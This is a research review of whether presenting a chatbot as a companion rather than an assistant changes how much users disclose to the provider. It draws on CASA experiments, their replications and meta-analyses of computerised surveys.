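# Relational Framing of Chatbots and What Users Disclose to the Companies Behind Them

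## The question and what would answer it

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Some companies present theirs as an assistant for getting work done, and others as a friend or companion with a name, a personality and an interest in how the user's day went. People tell personal things to both kinds, and what they type normally reaches the provider, which is the company or other institution that runs the program. Researchers in communication, psychology and computer science study whether presenting a chatbot as a friend or companion leads people to disclose more, and whether it still does when they have the provider in mind.

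Suppose a woman has hidden a gambling debt from her husband. On Monday she writes about it to a chatbot that the app introduces as her companion. On Tuesday she sends the same message to a chatbot that the same company presents as an assistant. The example is hypothetical, but Grok is a real product with this arrangement. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) lists text and voice chat alongside AI companions as features of Grok, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) place Grok and its features under a single agreement with one company.

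The company holds the same sentence about her debt after either evening. The case doesn't show whether she would have mentioned the debt, or how much of the story she would have told, if she had met only the assistant. If users tell a chatbot labeled a companion things they would not tell an equally kind one labeled an assistant, the provider can learn more about them just by changing the label.

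### What counts as disclosure

The usual definitions of self-disclosure involve two people. *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (2023), a paper on how a chatbot's representation affects what users tell it, cites Cozby's definition, in which one person verbally passes information about themselves to another, and Griffin's, which adds that the sharing is voluntary and extends it to feelings, values and secrets. *Contextualizing Self-Disclosure to the Online Environment* (2022), a review of how researchers measure disclosure online, also describes one person sending a message about the self to another. A chatbot is not a person, so self-disclosure has to be defined more loosely, as telling another party something personal about oneself. The definition should keep Griffin's condition that the sharing is voluntary, which excludes whatever a company collects or infers without the user telling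 it anything, such as a phone's location.

Studies measure disclosure by its amount, its intimacy, its truthfulness, or the user's stated willingness to disclose. Amount is the easiest to measure because researchers can count words or personal facts. Intimacy, which many papers call depth, needs a scale. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) built a scale with five levels and had a language model write lines for simulated users at each. At the first level, the user thinks about fetching a latte, which discloses nothing. At the second, they mention looking at sketches for a new device. At the third, they express a preference, such as loving the feel of a prototype in the hand. At the fourth, they raise a question of personal meaning, such as wanting a creative director's job but being unable to tell whether the spotlight or the control attracts them. At the fifth, their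 chest tightens before they press send, and they feel like a fraud.

Another model then judged the depth of the informational, cognitive and emotional content in each line that contained disclosure. A line with one deep type of content was rated at the second-deepest level, and a line with two or more at the deepest. A plain count of personal facts would give the prototype and the feeling of fraud one point each.

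The measures can also differ for a single user. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen people with experience of companion apps, and quote one who had shared private information about mental health but used a fake name. That person would score high on intimacy, but their score on truthfulness would depend on which detail the researcher checked. Stated willingness is further removed from behaviour, because it is the user's own forecast or recollection. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of chatbot use and well-being, asked users how willing they were to disclose and also sorted topics from donated chat histories into high and low disclosure. Finding more disclosure on one of these measures does not guarantee finding more on another.

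### The label and the manner

Relational framing is presenting a chatbot as having a relationship with the user, such as friend, companion, mentor or teammate. A provider can do this with one line of text. Warmth is friendly, caring and attentive behaviour in the chatbot's words or voice, whatever relationship it claims. A chatbot labelled an assistant can ask how the user's job interview went and respond kindly to the answer, while one labelled a companion can be curt. The persona is the chatbot's whole presentation, made up of its name, role, manner and backstory.

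"Assistant" is also a role, so the comparison is between two presentations. A chatbot with no stated role would be a third baseline.

Products tend to change several of these things at once, so users' own comparisons are hard to interpret. Many of the people Chiu and Foote interviewed said they were more guarded with general chatbots such as ChatGPT than with their companions. One called ChatGPT "the very intelligent box that I put information into", while the companion felt more like a person. But the interviewees credited the companion's memory of past conversations as well as its personality, and the two products came from different companies. Some interviewees said they had at first felt more comfortable with smaller providers than with major technology firms. These comparisons are good evidence that people experience a difference, but poor evidence about how much of it comes from the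 stated relationship rather than from manner, memory or the identity of the provider.

Two theories give reason to expect the label to matter by itself. The first, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), holds that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, even though they know computers are not people. The second is Omarzu's model of disclosure, which *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* sets out in three steps. A person considers whether there is a social benefit to gain, such as affirmation or relief from distress, then whether disclosing is a plausible way to get it, and then what the risks are, such as rejection or embarrassment. A companion label could affect any of these steps, by leading people to expect the kind of benefit that confiding brings, to see confiding as the natural way to get it, and to expect that the listener will not reject them.

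Relational framing could also reduce disclosure. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) use the term "quasi-relationships" for patterns of interaction that mimic human relationships in some ways, even if the AI system is not a real companion. They expect these patterns will often increase disclosure by creating rapport and a sense of give and take. But they call their predictions tentative, and they also review studies in which people felt uneasy with humanlike machines and held back. A user who finds it creepy when software claims to be a friend may tell it less than they would tell an assistant, so any definition of the effect has to allow negative values.

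### Two audiences in one conversation

Privacy researchers distinguish between hiding something from people and hiding it from institutions. Raynes-Goldie (2010), in *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning*, reported on a year of fieldwork in Toronto during the early spread of Facebook. Younger users cared about their personal information, but they worried more about social privacy, meaning privacy from other people, than about institutional privacy. Later work often calls roughly the same two kinds horizontal and vertical privacy. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media*, define horizontal privacy as privacy towards peers and vertical privacy as privacy towards institutions: advertisers, law enforcement, government officials and social media companies. For example, blocking a cousin protects horizontal privacy, while signing up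 under a pseudonym protects vertical privacy.

When two people talk through a messaging service, it is fairly easy for them to trust each other while distrusting the company that carries their messages. Masur, in *Situational Privacy and Self-Disclosure*, gives the example of a chat with a good friend over an encrypted messenger. The friend can read the messages, and encryption keeps others out.

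That separation is not possible with most chatbots. Chiu and Foote point out that the platform creates and runs the companion, so the conversation partner and the system that collects the data share one channel. The woman with the gambling debt cannot tell the companion and keep it from the company, because whatever she types to the companion goes to the company. She may still feel that she has confided in someone safe, and she has some grounds for this in the horizontal sense, because the companion does not know her husband. But her vertical exposure is the same as if she had typed the secret into a form.

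The merger is more or less complete depending on where the program runs and what the provider keeps. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) reports that Apple handles some requests on the user's device, while Meta's policy lets it use conversations with Meta AI to personalize content and, outside certain sensitive topics, advertising.

Masur's fieldwork suggests why the merger might affect behaviour. He followed the smartphone communication of 164 people over two weeks and asked them about the situation right after they communicated. They reported sharing private information when the recipients were few, trustworthy and psychologically close. Those recipients were other people, so applying the finding to chatbots is an extrapolation. Still, a companion chatbot seems to fit these criteria very well, because it is a single partner that presents itself as close, and the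 company affects the user's judgment only if the user thinks of it.

### The question in symbols

Let D(r, w, i) be the average disclosure, on some chosen measure, by people who use a chatbot under relationship r, with warmth w, and with awareness i of the institution behind it. Here r is either "companion" or "assistant", w runs from cool to warm, and i from low to high. The extra framing effect is

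D(companion, w, i) − D(assistant, w, i),

with w and i the same in both terms. It is the difference in disclosure between a companion-framed and an assistant-framed chatbot whose behaviour is equally warm.

D has to be an average over groups because nobody can come to both chatbots without prior experience of the other. By the time someone writes to the second, they have already told their story to the first. The standard remedy is to assign people to one version or the other at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in how talkative or troubled they are.

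The answer depends heavily on which versions of a chatbot are compared. Suppose four groups of users each have one session with a different version, awareness of the company is low in every group, and researchers count the personal items that the average user mentions.

| | Cool behaviour | Warm behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 4 | 6 |
| Companion | 4.5 | 7.5 |

The raw gap between the warm companion and the cool assistant is 7.5 − 4 = 3.5 items. Making the assistant warm without changing its label adds 6 − 4 = 2 items, and changing the label but keeping the chatbot cool adds 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. Together these account for 2.5 of the 3.5 items. The remaining 1, which statisticians call an interaction, appears only when the chatbot is both warm and labeled a companion, perhaps because kindness has more effect when it comes from a supposed friend.

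The framing effect is 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 for warm chatbots, the sum of the 0.5 and the 1, but only 0.5 for cool chatbots. A team that compared a typical companion product with a terse assistant would correctly calculate a difference of 3.5, while a team that tested the label on cool chatbots would correctly calculate 0.5. The 1.5 is more useful for companions on the market, since hardly anyone would design a cool one.

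### Bringing in the company

The question about institutions is whether the extra framing effect persists when i is high. It is easy to confuse this with the separate question of whether people say less when they think about the company.

In the same invented example, suppose a notice above the text box now names the company and reminds users that it stores the conversation. With this notice, the warm assistant's figure drops from 6 items to 5. If the warm companion's figure drops from 7.5 to 6.5, people disclose less, but the companion label still adds 1.5 items. If the companion's figure drops to 5.5, a third of that effect remains, and if it drops to 5, none does. Researchers who showed the notice only to users of the companion would see a decline in all three cases and could not tell whether the framing effect had changed. They would also need to test the assistant with and without the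 notice.

Awareness is hard to measure. A user may know that a company stores the chat but not think about it while typing, or may think about it and not care. Surveys mostly measure concern instead, and their results are mixed. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger cite a study of social media in which worry about other people and worry about organisations were each associated with less and shallower disclosure. They also cite a study of AI voice assistants in which more concerned users did not disclose less. They argue that the results differ partly because researchers have often used a general question about online privacy to predict a specific act, such as giving one's real name.

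Even a well-matched correlation between concern and disclosure would provide little evidence about framing, because it does not compare a companion with an assistant. To test framing, an experimenter has to change what users have in mind during the conversation, both when the chatbot is labeled a companion and when it is labeled an assistant, and then check that the manipulation worked.

### Holding warmth fixed

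In this report, warmth means how the chatbot behaves, and perceived warmth means how warm the user judges that behaviour to be. The label may change perceived warmth even when the chatbot's words stay the same, and any resulting change in disclosure is part of the label's effect. An analysis that statistically controls for perceived warmth could therefore remove part of the effect it is meant to measure.

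Researchers can easily keep a chatbot's behaviour constant by scripting its replies. Everyone then gets the same questions and sympathetic remarks, but the conversation is less realistic because a scripted reply cannot respond to what the user has just said. Modern chatbots generate each reply based on the conversation so far. Kwok and colleagues gave language models the same current message after different histories of disclosure and found that the responses could differ, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's way of seeing things. Most of these differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of shallow conversation without personal material. The users were simulated, so the study did not measure how much people disclose.

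In a live experiment, the label can also change how the chatbot behaves, which complicates the result. Suppose the companion label leads people to open up slightly more in their first message. The model then has a more personal history to respond to, so its later replies may differ from those the assistant group receives and may draw out more disclosure. By the tenth message, the two groups are talking to chatbots that behave differently, although the experimenter gave both the same instructions. The label still caused the final difference in disclosure, but that difference includes the effect of the chatbot's changed behaviour, which the strict definition of the extra framing effect holds constant. Researchers can limit the problem by scoring the chatbot's replies as well as the user's messages, or by separately analysing what users write before the chatbot has said anything. That opening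 message gives the clearest view of the label's effect, but it would miss anything that appears only after the companion has responded kindly, which was two thirds of the effect in the invented example.

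## Experiments showing that people apply social rules to computers

CASA began as a method for designing experiments. The researcher takes a finding about how people treat other people, replaces one of the people with a computer, and reruns the study to see whether the result still holds. *Media Inequality in Conversation* (Shechtman and Horowitz, 2003) describes the method in roughly these terms, although its own results count against some of the findings the method produced. Most of the early studies came from Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University in the 1990s.

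An explanation of companion chatbots based on CASA depends on two claims. The first is that people follow social rules with machines. The second is that the word "companion" changes which rules they follow, from those for a stranger or a shop assistant to those for a friend. The Stanford experiments mostly concern the first claim, and only the one about teammates comes close to addressing the second.

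### Rating a computer to its face

In *The Media Equation*, which presents the early experiments, Reeves and Nass (1996) introduce the politeness study with a hypothetical phone call. If one of them called a reader to ask how well she liked the book, she would probably be polite and say it was fine. If somebody else called, she might be more critical. In the experiment, a computer took the author's place and asked users to evaluate it.

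*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated an experiment that first appeared in 1994. Each participant sat at a computer that presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenters said the program would choose facts to suit what the participant already knew, but everyone got the same 20 in the same order. Participants then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions. The program told every participant that eight answers were right, and praised its own teaching as it reviewed them. Participants then rated the sessions on a list of adjectives that included "helpful", "competent" and "warm", some on the computer that had taught them and others on an identical computer in another room.

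The program's self-praise made it clear that the polite answer was a favorable one. Otherwise, the program had few human traits that might prompt politeness. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no pictures of people or language that suggested feelings.

The ten people who answered on the teaching computer gave it an average of 5.6 on the study's index, while the ten who answered next door gave it 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less. The experimenters took this as a sign of white lies, because they believed that frank opinions vary more than polite ones. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports two versions of the experiment with 30 people each. In the first, which used text, a third group filled in a paper questionnaire and also rated the computer lower than people who answered on the machine itself. The second version used a computer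 with a voice and gave the same results.

Both computers were in the same laboratory, and the same researchers collected the answers from each. A participant who thought only about who would read the ratings had no reason to rate one computer more kindly than the other. The woman with the gambling debt is in a similar position, since her companion and her assistant pass everything to the same company. If the politeness result is sound, people can respond differently to two machines even when the same institution is behind both.

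But the participants who treated the computer socially were less candid, so the result doesn't point towards more disclosure. A user who feels some regard for a companion chatbot might admit to a debt more readily and still hide that its advice about the debt was useless.

### The blue team

In *Can computers be teammates*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told people what their relationship to the computer was, which makes the experiment the closest precedent for the companion label. They asked 56 students to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank 12 items by their value for survival. Each student then exchanged views about every item with a computer. The program produced its ranking by applying a fixed rule to the student's, so an item the student ranked second came out fifth, and every student faced the same amount of disagreement. Its comments on the items were also the same for everyone.

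Half the students heard that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half heard that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Independently of the colours, half the students were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

The shared evaluation affected everything the experimenters measured. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team and saw the computer as more similar to themselves. They also thought more highly of its information, were more open to its influence, and moved closer to its suggestions in their final rankings. The team name had no detectable effect on any of these measures, alone or combined with the shared evaluation.

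Nass and colleagues argue that the null result for the name is not just due to having too few participants. They note that the test statistic for the name was below 1 on every measure, about what chance alone would produce, while for the shared evaluation it ranged from about 5 to 28. This argument is weaker than it sounds because, with 28 students on each side of the comparison, the true effect of the name could still be as large as about half a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) in either direction. By the same rough conversion, the shared evaluation moved the feeling of being on a team by nearly a standard deviation. The name therefore probably did much less than the shared evaluation, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the name.

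In the experiment, labelling a computer a teammate did not lead people to rate it more favourably, though later writers have sometimes reported that it did. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) describes the finding this way, which would seem to support the expectation that a companion label works.

Nass and colleagues suggest that a team name might work only when it can lead people to feel that they depend on each other, and half their students had been told that they did not. The name had no added effect on the other half either, perhaps because the shared evaluation had already created that feeling. On this account, whether "companion" resembles "blue team" depends on what users take it to mean. It is a name, but it also suggests that someone has a stake in how the user is doing, and a stake is what influenced people in the 1996 experiment. Neither manipulation closely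 matches a companion app, since no user expects to share a grade with one.

In a minor finding, students who expected a shared evaluation judged the computer's information to be friendlier, although the text on the screen was identical. A sentence about the relationship had made the computer seem warmer without changing its behaviour. The study measured affiliation, influence and conformity, so it doesn't show whether the sentence would also have made students more forthcoming about themselves. Influence doesn't imply disclosure, since someone can accept a teammate's opinion of a flashlight without revealing anything personal.

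### Returning a favour

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, studied reciprocity, the expectation that people help those who have helped them. They looked at what people would do for a computer, whereas the experiments described above measured what people said about a computer or accepted from it.

The researchers assigned 76 people at random to one of four conditions. In the first task, the computer appeared to search the web for information the participant needed, and it returned either very useful or mediocre results. In the second, apparently unrelated task, participants could make as many colour comparisons as they liked to help the computer build a palette that matched human perception. Half did the second task on the same computer as the first, and half on an identical one.

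Among people who had received good help, those who stayed with the same computer completed an average of 11.0 comparisons, while those who switched to another computer completed 5.9. Those who stayed also spent longer on the task (104 seconds, compared with 60) and made fewer mistakes. Among people who had received poor help, those who stayed with the same computer made more mistakes than those who switched, a result Fogg and Nass call retaliation.

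The four conditions rule out the possibility that people worked less only because they had moved to another machine, perhaps feeling that the main task was over. If that were the whole explanation, people who had received poor help should also have done worse after moving, but they made fewer mistakes.

The favour also gave the computer information, since participants who compared colours revealed something about how they see, though hardly anything they would mind a stranger knowing. If people also reciprocate with private information, an assistant can obtain disclosure by helping them. Someone who has just saved an afternoon of work by using a tax assistant has a reason to return the favour that someone making small talk with a companion does not. Reciprocity could therefore narrow the gap in disclosure between companions and assistants as easily as widen it.

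The favour result may also be fragile. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) repeated part of the study with psychology students at the University of Utah in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*. In their version, the computer gave either relevant or irrelevant facts about desert survival and reported a score of 47 or 13 out of 50. It then asked for help ranking colours by brightness. Students did not do significantly more rankings for the helpful computer.

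This evidence is weaker than the phrase "failed replication" suggests. Each participant stayed on one computer, so Gerritsen and colleagues did not repeat the comparison that produced 11.0 against 5.9. They also removed seven of their 61 participants for doing unusually many favours, even though a strong sense of obligation would have shown in those people. The remaining 54 averaged about 11 favours with a slightly larger standard deviation, so a difference of five favours could easily have gone undetected. The safest reading is that the original finding has been tested once, imperfectly, and was not supported.

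### Trading confidences

In *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), Youngme Moon, who had worked on the teammate study, applied reciprocity to disclosure. She wanted to know how a computer could get consumers to reveal intimate information, and in her first experiment she found two factors that affect whether they do.

One social rule the experiments tested was reciprocity. The computer gave facts about itself before it asked a question. In an invented example, a program might say that it sometimes shuts down for reasons its engineers have never found, and then ask what the user likes least about themselves. When a person confides something like this, the listener feels some pressure to confide something in return. The user knows the computer has nothing to be embarrassed about, so anyone who feels that pressure is following the rule even though the reason for it is missing.

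The other was sequence. Strangers usually talk about things like their hometowns before their divorces, and a question about divorce that would be rude at the start of a conversation may be welcome later. Moon's computer could follow the same order, starting with mild questions and moving on to intimate ones. Sequence matters when comparing two chatbots, because people can answer the same question differently depending on what came before it.

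Her second experiment provided evidence that an intimate exchange can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. A customer's disclosure is therefore valuable to a company both for the information it contains and because the act of disclosing may change how the customer deals with the company next.

Some of this could happen without a social rule. A preface makes the computer's turn longer, and people may write more in answer to a longer prompt. A control preface of the same length, with nothing about the computer in it, can address this. It is harder to rule out that the computer's statement serves as an example. A user who has just read a frank account of a defect knows what sort of answer is expected and may give one without feeling obliged to. The provider gets the disclosure either way, but the distinction matters for CASA because only the feeling of obligation is evidence of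 a social rule.

Moon varied reciprocity and the order of questions. She did not vary whether the computer was a companion or an assistant, or whether it behaved warmly or coolly, so her results don't estimate the extra effect of framing. They do identify reciprocity as a possible confound. A companion persona with a hometown, a bad job and an ex-boyfriend has far more to disclose about itself than an assistant does. If a team compares the two and finds that users disclose more to the companion, part of the difference may come from the companion's own disclosures, which the same company could have written for the assistant.

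A chatbot can talk about itself without being warm, for example by flatly stating its processor speed. Two chatbots matched for warmth could therefore still differ in whether they talk about themselves, so the comparison has to hold that fixed as well. Later researchers have varied it directly in experiments with chatbots and robots.

### Mindlessness and its rivals

Stanford researchers argued that people are polite to computers without thinking about it. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon class politeness and reciprocity as overlearned behaviours, which people have practised so often that a familiar situation is enough to trigger them. Psychologists call such a routine a script, a remembered sequence like the one a regular follows to order a drink at a bar. On this account, a computer that asks a question in plain language resembles a familiar situation closely enough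 to trigger the script, and the user disregards the evidence that nobody is there.

Reeves and Nass added an evolutionary argument, which Heyselaar summarises. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved in a richly social way was alive and usually human. People therefore evolved quick, automatic responses to social behaviour, and a few decades of computing is far too little time to have changed them. This leads to the testable prediction that experience with computers should not weaken these responses. Reeves and Nass made this prediction themselves and claimed that it held for every group they had tested.

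Nass and Moon reject the explanation that people respond this way out of anthropomorphism in the ordinary sense, a sincere belief that the object has human characteristics. The choice of participants gives them some support. The people in the politeness experiment used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, so they probably did not think the tutor had feelings. Nass and colleagues similarly argue that people who shout at their cars know what they are doing and soon stop, whereas students in the teammate study responded socially throughout a session of about 50 minutes without being aware of it.

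That rules out one alternative explanation, but there are others. Users might knowingly direct their manners at the programmer or the company. Researchers study this possibility under the name "source orientation", and Nass and Moon also reject it. Shechtman and Horowitz suggest that users might be playing along, because it is fun or because the situation seems to call for it. They also suggest that social behaviour may be hard to filter out of natural language, whoever the audience is.

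In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish objects that a laboratory experiment is already a social encounter between someone who gives instructions and someone who follows them, and thinks this tends to outweigh the social content of the task. The objection is not decisive, because both groups in the politeness study had the same experimenters and laboratory. A narrower version is harder to dismiss. Sending people to a different computer to evaluate the first one could suggest that the researchers want an independent opinion, which leaving them at the same computer would not. Those who moved might then be franker because they are cooperating with the experimenter, and the difference between the groups would not be evidence of politeness toward the computer.

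In the early experiments, researchers inferred mindlessness mostly from two observations: people behaved as the social rule predicts, and they did not think they were following it. Neither is a direct observation of how people were thinking. Gambino and colleagues raise the same problem for studies that found no social responses, which also did not establish whether participants were acting mindlessly. Later research has not settled whether thoughtful or automatic anthropomorphism drives social responses. The University of Florida's summary of the research, *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users’ Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, describes the findings as mixed.

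The dispute bears on whether reminding users of the company would change what they disclose. If people confide in a companion because they have decided to treat it as a friend, a reminder that a company stores the conversation gives them a reason to reconsider. If they confide automatically, they may read the reminder, agree with it and carry on, unless it is intrusive enough to interrupt the habit. CASA alone doesn't establish how intrusive it would have to be. But if people can be polite to something they know is a machine, they may also confide in a companion while knowing that a company stores what they say.

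### The politeness experiment, thirty years on

Heyselaar's replication followed the original script closely, including wording that kept the program from using the word "I". It had 132 participants, mostly students in their early twenties from a Dutch university's participant pool. Of these, 74 rated the computer on the machine they had used, and 58 rated it on an identical one next door. Heyselaar left out the paper questionnaire. "Spread" in the table is the average variation in people's answers to each item, which the original experimenters expected to be smaller when people are polite.

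| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, rating | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar, rating | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Original study, spread | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Heyselaar, spread | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The politeness effect no longer appears. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a study of manners and, with only ten people per group, quite possibly an overestimate. Heyselaar's sample was large enough that the null result makes even an effect of a third of a standard deviation unlikely under the new conditions.

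Heyselaar concludes that CASA may hold only for emergent technology, meaning machines that people are not yet used to. In the early 1990s, even daily users mostly wrote documents and email, and a computer that discussed their performance would have been new to them. But the replication used only one kind of machine, so it cannot show that novelty caused the difference in results. Its participants also came from a different country and generation than the original ones, and they rated a program that taught them American trivia.

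Heyselaar also offers an explanation that would preserve the original theory. People in 2022 were used to devices that share everything through the cloud, so they may have assumed that the first computer would receive what they typed into the second, and been polite on both. The table gives this some support, since both new groups rated the computer about as highly as the polite group in the original study, and well above the frank group. But comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries is risky, and people may have liked the program more. If the cloud explanation is right, the participants were thinking of the system that connected the two computers and no longer treated the first computer as a separate listener.

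FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one replication of the 1999 paper, by Leichtmann and Nitsch in 2020, and records that it also failed. They used robots instead of computers, which made theirs a conceptual replication, one that tests the same principle with different materials. Their null result is harder to interpret than Heyselaar's, because the principle could be wrong or the robot version may not have tested it well.

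A study of handheld computers fits the novelty explanation less well. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* describes 25 users who each carried out seven tasks on a smartphone or a PDA, a pocket computer that predates modern smartphones. None of them had used a PDA before. If unfamiliar technology brings out social behaviour, these people should have been polite, but they named fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. Gambino and colleagues, however, count a 2018 study of politeness towards mobile phones among the successes of CASA, and phones were familiar by then. Novelty therefore looks like a partial explanation at best.

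### A program or the person next door

A CASA experiment compares one computer with another, so it can show that people apply a social rule to machines, but not that they apply it as strongly as they do to other people. Shechtman and Horowitz compared how people respond to computers with how they respond to other people.

They used the desert problem again with 130 students, who typed their thoughts about each item and received a scripted reply. Some students believed the replies came from a computer program, and others believed they came from another student in the next room, but the scripts were the same. Those who believed they were writing to another student wrote more, about 35 words per comment compared with 28, and spent longer writing.

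The students differed more in what they wrote. Two coders, who did not know what each student believed, counted statements that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, commands, requests for advice and hostile remarks. Students who thought they were talking to a person made an average of 11.9 such statements over the conversation, and those who thought they were talking to a program made 2.8. When the script was bossy, students tried to exert influence in return only if they believed a person was behind it. Assertive students became openly hostile when they thought the bossy lines came from a person, but stayed calm when they thought the same lines came from a program.

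Shechtman and Horowitz coded self-disclosure as one category, with examples including a student who mentioned being a vegetarian and one who wrote "So I'm pretty much an idiot." They grouped such remarks with compliments, expressions of agreement and references to the partner, and reported the group as a whole. Students made significantly more of these connecting statements when they believed their partner was a person. This suggests that they may have disclosed more, but it does not establish how much of the increase was disclosure. The task, ranking survival gear, also gave students little reason to reveal much about themselves.

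These results are compatible with a modest version of CASA. The average of 2.8 was above zero, and the students who thought they were addressing a program still gave occasional compliments. The results are hard to reconcile with Reeves and Nass's own summary of their work, that media equal real life. More recent evidence from robots is similar. *One size fits all* (2026), which adapted a measure of considerate behaviour for use with robots, found that people acted less prosocially towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers had adjusted the setting and the materials.

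The two groups of students saw the same script on the same screen, but one phrase in the instructions produced a fourfold difference in how they behaved. A label can therefore matter a great deal when it changes what people believe they are talking to. Users of a companion app normally know that it is a program, and most companion labels only describe what the program is supposed to be to them. In that respect, these labels are more like "blue computer" than "the student next door".

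### New habits for new machines

Gambino and colleagues try to explain both the successes and the failures. They argue that CASA described people who had little experience with machines that behaved socially, and who therefore used the only scripts they had, which were for dealing with other people. People have since had much more practice. Household computer ownership in the United States rose from under 40 per cent in 1997 to over 80 per cent in 2016, and smartphone ownership among adults rose from 35 per cent in 2011 to 81 per cent in 2019. Machines have also gained voices, faces, memory and replies tailored to the user. People may therefore have developed scripts specifically for machines, and may follow them as mindlessly as they once followed the scripts for people.

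On this view, the Dutch students may have had a ready-made routine for filling in a questionnaire on a computer that did not include being polite to the computer. They were not necessarily thinking more carefully than the Stanford students.

The proposal is plausible, but it currently fits any result, because treating a machine like a person counts as using a human script and treating it any other way counts as using a machine script. To test the theory, researchers would have to specify in advance what the machine script contains. Gambino and colleagues accept that the scripts still have to be identified. They recommend starting with open-ended research, since controlled experiments are poorly suited to discovering routines that nobody has described.

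Current chatbots differ greatly from the tutor in the politeness study. They say "I", respond to what the user has just written, and may bring up last week's conversation. In response to Heyselaar, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that CASA should apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. The paper presents this as an expectation. The argument from richer cues seems stronger than the argument from novelty, because chatbots will not stay new for long. If novelty were the main cause, any effect on disclosure would fade as users got used to them. Heyselaar's null result comes from a program designed to be as impersonal as possible, so it is weak evidence about chatbots designed to be good company.

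Even if CASA applies fully to chatbots, that would not show that a companion label increases disclosure, because the assistant also says "I", remembers and replies. If those cues are enough to trigger social behaviour, both terms in the extra framing effect rise together. The difference between them grows only if the label makes people apply different social rules to the companion. A strong version of CASA could even reduce the label's expected effect, since it holds that people respond socially to almost anything that talks.

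Scripts learned from machines could affect disclosure more directly. People who have used or heard about both kinds of chatbot may have learned that an assistant is for drafting letters and a companion is for talking about one's life. They would then use the label to choose a routine. They would disclose more to the companion without mistaking it for a friend, just as people undress for a doctor without feeling intimacy. If this account is right, the effect should be larger among people who know what companion apps are for, whereas under the novelty account it should be larger among newcomers. An experiment that recorded participants' experience with chatbots could distinguish between the two accounts.

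People's responses to a machine can change over time, which complicates any such test. Gambino and colleagues cite a study in which people came to trust a smartphone agent only over two months of use, and another in which children's social responses to a robot declined as the robot failed to live up to them. Users' responses to a companion chatbot might change in either direction, and a single laboratory session, like those in the Stanford experiments, would miss both changes.

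## Experiments on who is asking: a person, a machine or an institution

While researchers at Stanford were testing whether people treat computers as social actors, survey researchers hoped that people would not. People asked about sensitive subjects such as cocaine or abortion adjust their answers to look better to the interviewer, but they might not do so for a computer. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) traces this idea to the first uses of computers for communication, and counts computerised psychiatric interviews among the earliest attempts to act on it.

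Survey respondents, unlike users of companion chatbots, know that an institution wants their answers, because a clinic, a university or an employer has asked for them. If they admit more to a machine than to a person, they do so knowing where the answers will end up, even if they aren't thinking about it as they type. Nobody in these studies called the computer a friend, so the studies can't measure the extra effect of that framing, but they can help distinguish between what people hide from a listener and what they hide from an organisation.

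### Computers against interviewers and paper

Weisband and Kiesler pooled 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. Each compared answers given on a computer with those given to an interviewer, on paper, or both, and each asked for undesirable, personal or sensitive information. Topics ranged from consumer complaints to criminal records. On average, people disclosed 0.33 standard deviations more on the computer. The results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain, and the average fell to 0.21 after Weisband and Kiesler removed six outliers.

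The computer's advantage depended on what it replaced. It was 0.62 over a face-to-face interview but only 0.20 over a paper form. Paper has no interviewer either, so most of the larger figure probably comes from removing the interviewer rather than from using a computer. Neither a companion chatbot nor an assistant chatbot involves a human interviewer, so any candour that comes from removing the interviewer is present under both labels.

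The advantage was 0.35 for sensitive questions and 0.16 for the rest. It was also larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Weisband and Kiesler had predicted this difference between groups, reasoning that people whose lives depend on other people's decisions have the most to fear from a candid answer. They concede that patients may differ in other ways, such as knowing less about computers.

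Like the politeness effect that Heyselaar failed to find, this one shrank with time. It was 0.63 in studies from 1969 to 1982 and well below that by the early 1990s. Weisband and Kiesler found no sign of one possible reason, that early users were careless because they didn't know the risks of typing secrets into a computer. Knowing more about computers evidently didn't make people more guarded with them. The effect was no smaller among students, who presumably knew more about computers than other adults did (0.29 against 0.16, a difference that could be chance). Weisband and Kiesler also cite an earlier survey in which computer scientists disclosed even more on a computer than other people did.

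A later and larger analysis, Gnambs and Kaspar's *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (2014), compared computer surveys only with paper ones. It combined 48 samples, totalling 125,672 people, who had answered questions about drugs, sex, crime and victimisation between 1991 and 2010. For each question, Gnambs and Kaspar divided the share of people who said yes on a computer by the share who said yes on paper. The average ratio was 1.19, so if ten people in a hundred admit to something on paper, about twelve admit to it on a computer.

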